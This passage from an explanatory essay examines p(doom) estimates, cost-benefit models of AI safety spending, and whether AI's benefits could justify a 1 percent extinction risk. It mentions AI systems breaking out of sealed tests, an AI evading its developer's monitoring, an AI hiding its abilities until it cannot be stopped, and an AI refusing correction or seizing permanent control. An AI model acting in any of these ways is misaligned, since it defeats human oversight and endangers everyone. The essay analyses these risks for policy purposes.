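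Bates concedes that the method fails if the answers for different steps are correlated, and Field's two clusters suggest that they are. In the two-step example, if the people who say 90 percent for one step also say 90 percent for the other, the only possible results are 81 percent and 1 percent. The arithmetic mean then rises from 25 to 41 percent, while the geometric mean stays at 9 percent.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

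In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make an earlier version of the argument that no validated method supports the estimates. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. Insurers can price a driver's policy because they have records of many similar drivers. Forecasters have compared extinction by AI to the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths and the extinction of animal species, but we can't learn from these cases whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

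Researchers can also calculate a risk from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one hits and how much damage it does. There is no such theory for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.

The remaining basis for trusting an estimate is the forecaster's track record, which can reveal little about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One knows the true probability of everything. The other does too, but never goes below 1 percent, so she announces 1 percent even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95 percent sure that the first would have the better score, someone would need to check about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

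The first of these numbers comes from a short calculation. If her minimum is ε, it affects only a share ε of all questions, and under the logarithmic rule she incurs a penalty of about ε on each of those. Her average disadvantage is about ε², which can't be distinguished from luck until she has made roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million for ε = 0.01. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

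Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The two argue that governments need reasons they can explain to citizens before restricting what people do, and that a gut feeling expressed as a percentage doesn't qualify. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that it must be possible to prove or disprove a scientific claim. If someone estimates a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and humanity survives, the estimate could still have been right.

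Their argument about track records counts against low estimates as well as high ones. A forecaster who gives rare events too low a probability will score badly once enough of them happen, but nobody would survive to score a forecaster who underestimated the risk of extinction. Track records therefore can't show that a 1 percent estimate is too high or that a one-in-a-million estimate is too low.

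### The case for using them anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has an estimate, stated or not. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and readers can reasonably ask how much the risk would increase. Calling a risk "negligible" is no clearer than calling it "very low", as Anthropic does.

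The defenders also see value in watching estimates change. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, newspapers were full of confident and contradictory predictions. But the forecasters could draw on many past invasions and on satellite images of the troops, so their success shows that people can forecast some unusual events well but doesn't show that they can forecast extinction.

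A more convincing reply is that putting numbers on beliefs exposes inconsistencies. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI shuts down a country's power grid at 1 percent. She also says that if the grid did go down, she would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to 1 percent. Then her estimate today should be at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what she said. She would not have noticed this if she had only called the risk tiny. The check doesn't show which of her numbers she should change, though.

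Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can help governments, because forecasters can build up a track record on those questions. So the two sides disagree mainly about the last step, which is predicting from AI's abilities whether it will destroy humanity.

### What should governments do if nobody knows?

Some people conclude that AI will be fine because nobody knows how dangerous it is. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. Not knowing how dangerous AI is gives us no reason to think it is safe, just as being unable to identify a mushroom gives us no reason to think it is safe to eat.

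Suppose a minister finds estimates of 10 percent, 0.1 percent and one in a million equally credible. Her own estimate should be their average, about 3.4 percent. To lower it to 0.1 percent, she would have to be about 99 percent sure that the people who say 10 percent are wrong. She can't be that sure if she also believes that nobody knows anything about the risk.

However, she doesn't have to find them equally credible. She can give practically no weight to Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecast of an alien landing, for example. Uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a risk is large or small. Worried people have to show that their estimates deserve more weight than the alien forecast, and they can point to AI systems that have already broken out of sealed tests and to progress that has outrun forecasts. Sceptics can reply that neither comes close to showing that AI could kill everyone.

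Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the simple form of the fallacy because they say governments should act. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. The panel's forecasts of less extreme harms can help identify such policies. The median expert put the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Better protection for power grids and hospitals would therefore be useful even if the risk of extinction were zero.

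A reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if it were. If the risk is 10 percent, protecting hospitals is still worthwhile but nowhere near enough. If forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they also can't justify confidence that restrictions would make things worse.

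A low estimate can't settle the matter either, because, as one of Hanania's readers noted, the forecaster may already have assumed that regulation will prevent the disaster. The panel's median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a government cited the panel's low estimates as a reason never to block a release, it would remove part of what may have kept those estimates low.

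Governments could start with measures that are useful at any level of risk and decide in advance what evidence would lead them to impose stricter ones. That evidence could be events that people can observe and forecast, such as an AI evading its developer's monitoring outside a test. Governments would then not have to agree on a p(doom), but they would be relying on a warning that comes early enough to act on. Some members of the panel expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, which is a reason to hold off on the stricter measures for now. Someone who expects a capable AI to hide its abilities until nobody could stop it has a reason to want them sooner.

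## How much does a 1 percent chance of extinction count for?

Suppose everyone agreed that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million. Gowers does a similar calculation when he asks whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He means 0.1 percentage points, such as a cut from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. A relative cut of 0.1 percent, from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, would save only 82,000 lives in expectation.

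The expected number of deaths is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast. If 100 planets like ours each ran the 1 percent risk, typically everyone would die on one planet and nobody would die on the other 99. That averages 82 million deaths per planet, though no planet would lose 82 million people.

A disease that gave each person a separate 1 percent chance of dying would also cause 82 million expected deaths, and in that case almost exactly 82 million people would die. Someone who cares only about expected deaths should think the two risks equally bad, although the disease is sure to leave more than eight billion survivors and the other risk might leave none. (Philosophers dispute whether an average is the right guide to a gamble that humanity can take only once.)

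### What a 1 percent risk of death is worth

Governments often put a price on safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It isn't the amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Researchers estimate it either by asking people what they would pay for safety or by looking at what they spend on things like bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work (Shulman and Thornley, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*). The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

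If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person (0.01 × $10 million). The economist Charles Jones starts from this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that it is more than the United States produces per person in a year, which is about $85,000. The sum seems less extravagant given that it would protect all the decades a person has left. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per person. Jones also compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

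The $100,000 figure extrapolates beyond the evidence, because people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not be able to pay a hundred times as much to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. It is also the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, which no available measure would do.

### How much should a country spend?

Jones built a model to work out what people should spend when money removes only part of the risk. He leaves AI's benefits largely aside by assuming that someone will build it anyway. In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. If s is the share of income they spend on safety, the best share satisfies:

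s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent instead, the best share is 8.3 percent a year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent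 of income. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. He placed no value on future generations in any of these calculations.

However, the spending looks far too high for the safety it buys. Ten years at 15.8 percent is about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 a person, and it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The mismatch seems to arise because V is measured in years while s is a share of ten years' income. If V is also in ten-year periods, it is 18 rather than 180, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above about 2.4 percent. Jones gave the same average of about 8 percent in slides from July 2025.

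This result depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes, so it doesn't show that safety spending is a waste. In the main case, Jones makes the pessimistic assumption that spending a full year of US output, about $28 trillion ($85,000 for each of 330 million Americans), would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point.

### The case for cheap precautions

Shulman and Thornley think some precautions are much better value. They consider global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. Humanity might still recover from one. They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics, and calculate a 17 percent chance of at least one, or about 1.85 percent a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying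 in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The total may be a little high even if Ord is right, because his 10 percent estimate for AI covers existential risk, which includes outcomes in which people survive without control of their future.

Their proposed package includes monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, developing better protective equipment, strengthening nuclear agreements and funding research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of American lives saved is:

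0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000

The calculation uses 5/9 because a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of a population of up to 9 billion. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, which gives a benefit of about $1.27 trillion. They then discount that by 7 percent a year for ten years, because this kind of analysis gives less weight to later benefits. The package is still worth $646 billion, well above its cost, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of half a percentage point, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

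The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That may well be true, but it's a judgement, and they concede that they don't have space to defend it fully. By their most cautious figures, the package fails the cost-benefit test if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

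The AI part is much easier to justify. It costs up to $10 billion, so by the same figures it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Even someone who doubts most of what people worried about AI say could find a reduction that small plausible.

Shulman and Thornley assume that each dollar removes about 28 times as much risk as Jones assumes in his main case. Both could be right, since the first few billion dollars can fund the best projects, leaving less effective ones for the trillionth dollar.

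The precautions seem to be good value, yet governments haven't already paid for them. Shulman and Thornley's explanation is that anyone who works for a safer world carries much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Countries have the same problem. By the cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

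### If future people count

None of these calculations depends on whether anyone survives, which the philosopher Derek Parfit thought mattered more than anything else. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* quotes his view that destroying mankind would be "much worse than most people think".

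With today's population, a war that killed 99 percent of people would kill about 8.1 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 82 million more. If only these deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater than the first, because the survivors of a 99 percent war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years or more.

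People who hold a person-affecting view can disagree, because they think outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, often only those alive now. On this view, nobody is worse off because a future person never exists. They can still think extinction is worse than the number of deaths suggests, because it would also end every culture and leave everyone's projects unfinished.

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. He assumed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for 100 years, which makes 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) future lives. He considered this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million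 lives (10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8). Counting only people alive today, the same reduction would save 82 lives in expectation. On his estimate, removing a full 1 percent risk would be worth 100 trillion lives.

### Why later dangers matter

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) objects that surviving one danger doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive for a billion years, because it would also have to survive every other danger in each of those ten million centuries. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of that, it would need to keep the risk to about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for this century alone. People today can do something about this century's risk, but probably very little about the risk a million years from now.

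To see how much this matters, suppose v people live in each century and every later century carries the same existential risk, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of centuries, including this one, is:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

Lowering this century's risk by an amount a therefore adds a × v/r lives in expectation. Here is what removing 1 percentage point is worth if 10 billion people live in each century:

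| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 500 million |
| 10% | 10 | 1 billion |
| 1% | 100 | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 100 trillion |

This century's people account for 100 million of the lives in every row. With a continuing risk of 20 percent, counting future generations makes removing a 1 percent risk today only five times as valuable. The total reaches Bostrom's 100 trillion lives only if later centuries are almost perfectly safe.

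So the more dangerous someone expects later centuries to be, the less value they should place on removing a 1 percent risk now. *High risk, low reward*, another of Thorstad's papers, illustrates this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die even if they make Saturday safe, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

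The value of reducing one risk also depends on the other dangers in the same century. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to lower biological risks by 1 percent of their current level. In one version of their model, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money affects only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

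Thorstad's remaining objection is that the future population may be small. Women have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and the figure is well below 2 in many countries. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the global average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing wipes humanity out. Removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would then save at most about 300 million future lives in expectation. That is still more than the 82 million lives it would save in expectation among people alive now, but far less than Bostrom's 100 trillion.

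### A small chance of a very long future

Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion reply that the risk may be high now but become very low once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century after that. Thorstad calculates that lowering this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent would then be worth as much as 16 centuries of human life. If the 20 percent risk lasts 50 centuries instead of two, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

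Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People who think the risk is high attribute this to new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large drop in risk. He doesn't try to answer the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This omission matters when deciding how much weight to give a 1 percent risk from AI, because AI could make a long future possible as well as destroy it.

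Other critics say that Thorstad needs to be surer than anyone can be. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent a century and a 10 percent chance that it stays at one in a million. The expected number of centuries is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000,000, or about 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the low-risk case. Even if the low-risk case had a probability of only 5 in a million, it would contribute as much to the total as the high-risk case.

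The same reply works for population. Suppose that if nobody causes an existential catastrophe this century, there is a 1 percent chance that Bostrom's 10^16 people will live. The expected number of future people is then still at least 10^14, and Geruso and Spears's projection hardly affects it.

This reply seems right if expected value is the correct guide, and it means that Thorstad's objections don't refute Bostrom unless long, safe futures are extraordinarily unlikely. But it depends on a credence that humanity will become almost perfectly safe, whereas Bostrom's calculation seemed to need only the fact that the future could be long. There is no more evidence for that credence than for p(doom). If it has to be one in a billion or less, many people will suspect that expected value is the wrong guide, rather than that their priorities are wrong.

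### What doesn't depend on the far future

Someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to care about a 1 percent risk. Malaria charities can save a life for about $5,000, according to a GiveWell estimate cited by Thorstad. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8.2 million people in expectation, so it would be better value than those charities if it cost less than about $41 billion. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be better value only if it cost less than about $410,000. People who agree to count only those alive today can therefore still disagree about whether to fund AI safety, because they disagree about how much the money would reduce the risk.

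Stronger conclusions depend on counting the people who could live in the far future. Without them, there is little reason to agree with Parfit that the last 1 percent of deaths matter more than the first 99, or with Bostrom that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. They are also the main reason to build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation, since refuges would save few of the people alive now but might allow all later generations to exist.

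Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to act as if the loss of future generations outweighs everything else. On that view, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, but voters would remove a government that did. Shulman and Thornley would rather persuade citizens to care more about the future and let governments spend what citizens are willing to pay. They think an average of $5 a year from each American, or $1.65 billion a year in total, would be enough for extensive refuges.

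They also think a government relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first. Their reasons are that the best precautions are already worthwhile for people alive today, and that each precaution leaves less risk for the next one to remove. For example, if two precautions would each halve a 1 percent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

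This approach works less well for an existential catastrophe that kills nobody. If AI permanently took control but let everyone live, it would add nothing to the 82 million expected deaths, so a calculation based on the value of a statistical life would leave it out. People alive today might still pay a lot to prevent it, because they value their freedom. But most of the people who lost their say over the future would not have been born yet.

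## Could AI's benefits justify a 1 percent risk?

A 1 percent risk of extinction would be indefensible if people got nothing for taking it, but AI might bring much faster economic growth or cures for most diseases. Suppose humanity can either build advanced AI now or never build it. Let U(with AI) be the value of the future if AI goes well and U(without AI) its value if nobody builds AI, and count death as zero. Someone who goes by expected value should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below:

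1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

If AI would make the future twice as good, a risk of up to 50 percent is worth taking. A 1 percent risk is worth taking if AI would make the future more than about 1 percent better.

The formula changes if the catastrophe isn't death. Suppose the future is worth 100 with AI and 95 without it. If death counts as 0, the limit is 5 percent. It would fall to 2.5 percent if the catastrophe were a permanent tyranny worth −100, and rise to 10 percent if people survived with lives worth 50.

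### How much better is it to be richer?

Jones (2023) applies this test in *The A.I. Dilemma* to an AI that raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 percent. The answer depends heavily on the risk aversion coefficient, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. With 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with 3 it adds a quarter as much.

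Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Starting from that value of 6, this is how much a year of life is worth as people get richer:

| Consumption | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times today's | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times today's | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
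| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that improvement anyway, so AI mostly makes it happen sooner. Under Jones's formula, which gives less weight to later years, the future is worth 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

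These are his limits for a one-off risk:

| Coefficient | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 percent growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A 1 percent risk is below every limit in the table, though not always by much. By the same formula, the limit for 10 percent growth falls to about 1 percent at a coefficient of 4. If AI raised growth only from 2 to 3 percent a year, the limit would be 1.5 percent at a coefficient of 2 and 0.65 percent at a coefficient of 3.

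Jones also considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Running it is worthwhile at first, because a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. With a coefficient of 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent, and with 3, after about two and a half years, at 2 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they shouldn't start at all, whatever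 the coefficient.

Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan and nobody discounted the future, a 50 percent chance of death would leave life expectancy unchanged. Jones assumes AI would halve the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With discounting, this would justify a 25 percent risk even if AI made nobody richer.

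The limit also depends on how well off people already are. With a coefficient of 2 and no gain in lifespan, Jones's formula gives a limit of 10 percent for someone who consumes half the American average and 2.4 percent for someone who consumes twice the average. People in poor countries could reasonably want to take a risk that people in rich countries reject.

### Why another model allows only 0.28 percent

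Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter limit. They ask what a benevolent planner should do about AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people. In their baseline, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, the coefficient is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The planner should accept an immediate, one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent, and a 1 percent risk is more than three times that limit.

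The gap comes mainly from how the two models value being alive. Growiec and Prettner count life as worth nothing at the lowest level of consumption that keeps a person alive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Putting Jones's six into their baseline and changing nothing else raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The coefficient doesn't explain the gap, because Jones's model gives a limit of about 10 percent with a coefficient of 1.5. Growth doesn't explain it either, because faster growth makes the gamble more attractive.

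A value of 430 is hard to reconcile with how people behave. It implies that someone who consumes $47,000 a year values each year of life at about $20 million, or 40 years at $800 million. That person would pay about $80,000, well over a year's consumption, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The 0.28 percent limit therefore looks far too strict to describe what people want for themselves.

Growiec and Prettner could reply, like Parfit, that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Jones's model doesn't allow for this, since it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He says many people feel the chance of extinction is worse, which could justify stricter limits, but neither model shows how much stricter they should be.

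With a coefficient of 1, the two models are fairly close, because Growiec and Prettner's limit rises to 45 percent. The same planner would still give up 87.5 percent of everyone's consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10 percent risk. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, losing seven-eighths of it only sets people back by about seven years. So a risk can be worth taking when the alternative is no AI at all, and still be worth a great deal of money to reduce.

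Growiec and Prettner also consider catastrophes that come later. An AI might start out with good goals but refuse correction when circumstances change, and cause extinction after 50 years. The planner would accept up to a 1.2 percent chance of that, because at a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss 50 years away counts for less than a quarter as much as an immediate one. The planner would build AI even if extinction were certain, as long as it was at least 196 years away. But if the danger kept growing as people got richer, the planner would never build it.

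### AI as risky surgery

Nick Bostrom's earlier work made future generations the main reason to worry about extinction, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the question for people alive today. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die during the operation, but will die of the disease without it. Everyone alive today is also going to die, and about 170,000 people die every day.

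In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and everyone then has the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Adding just about five months would make up for a 1 percent risk.

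Bostrom doesn't conclude that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He told one critic that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and he writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The simple model also leaves out risk aversion. Most people wouldn't bet their lives on a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won. Bostrom accounts for this with a curve on which doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. Using that curve in the simple model lowers the limit only from 97 percent to about 93 percent.

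Others might say that about seventy good years are enough, in which case most of the 1,400 years are worth little. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom's later models let people choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Under these models, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low, and to wait a few years if it is high. An early launch is also better when safety improves very quickly, because there is soon little left to gain from waiting, or very slowly, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The best choice under these models can still be a frightening gamble. If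 the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to wait about nine years and then launch with the risk still at 32 percent.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because researchers can then study that system directly. His motto is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it. In some of his scenarios, people should speed up development to reach that stage sooner.

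The best time to launch also depends on the results of safety tests. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent, so a single pass does little to distinguish them. The tests are better at exposing very dangerous systems, and they help only if developers are willing to delay after a failure.

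### Who agreed to the operation?

Unlike a patient with heart disease, who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that it is reasonable to first ask for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. Majority consent would still expose a minority to a risk they had rejected, but a ban would also bind people who didn't agree to it, including anyone who is dying and would gladly take the chance.

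Häggström also doubts that people want what is good for them according to Bostrom's models. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and people do accept risky surgery when they are ill enough. But Bostrom's models count only how long and how well people live, and many people also want their culture to continue or their grandchildren to have children.

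Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves them for later work, but Häggström thinks he should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first. The omission greatly affects the answer. In the simple model, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as a plan that kills 82 million people for certain and gives everyone else very long lives. Most people would find the plan monstrous, even though it would be sure to leave survivors, while the gamble might leave none. Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same.

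Individual gains and losses also differ from the average. A 1 percent risk takes 0.05 years of life expectancy from someone with five years left to live, and 0.6 years from someone with 60 left. If the launch is delayed by a decade, the first person will probably die before it happens, while the second has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. This assumes that they would get the new treatments. If a few companies or countries kept most of the benefits, everyone else would bear the same risk for much less benefit.

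Growiec and Prettner suggest that a few company bosses or political leaders might decide for everyone whether AI's benefits justify the risk, and that, judging by their careers, these people have exceptionally little fear of existential risk.

### Answers to great questions, and fewer other dangers

Besides wealth and long life, AI might bring knowledge. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest risk of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 2 percent. By the formula at the start of this section, a value of 2 percent would mean he thinks the answers would make the future about 2 percent better. Someone with little interest in such questions might have a Faust parameter of zero, but they have no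 less at stake than he does.

AI might also reduce other existential risks, for example by designing vaccines against engineered pandemics or helping countries avoid nuclear war. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's estimate of a total existential risk of about 16.7 percent by 2100, with about 10 percentage points coming from AI. That leaves roughly 6.7 percent for everything else. Suppose the risk from AI is only 1 percent, and AI halves the other risks to 3.35 percent. The total risk is then:

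1 − 0.99 × 0.9665 ≈ 4.3 percent

Building AI would lower the total risk from 6.7 percent to 4.3 percent, a net drop of 2.4 percentage points. To offset its own 1 percent risk, AI would need to cut the other risks by about a seventh.

Metaculus users are less worried about other dangers. They put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, according to Growiec and Prettner, with about 3 points of that from AI. That leaves about 2 percent for everything else, so an AI with a 1 percent risk would have to roughly halve the other risks to break even. If the other risks came to less than 1 percent, even removing them all wouldn't be enough. AI could also make the other risks worse by helping someone design a pathogen or by raising tensions between nuclear powers. If it raised them from 6.7 to 8 percent, the total, including AI's own 1 percent, would be about 8.9 percent.

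### What a year's delay is worth

All these limits come from comparing building AI with never building it, but people could also build it later. Jones says it may be best to wait until further delay no longer lowers the risk. So even if the risk is low enough to make building AI now better than never building it, waiting may still be better.

Suppose AI released today would carry a 1 percent risk of extinction, and a year of safety work would halve it. Waiting that year would save 41 million lives in expectation (0.005 × 8.2 billion). But about 62 million people would die during the year, at 170,000 deaths a day. Waiting therefore saves more lives only if AI, released immediately, would have prevented fewer than about two-thirds of those deaths. A second year of work would cut the risk from 0.5 to 0.25 percent and save only about 20 million lives in expectation, so the threshold for waiting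 again falls to about a third of that year's deaths.

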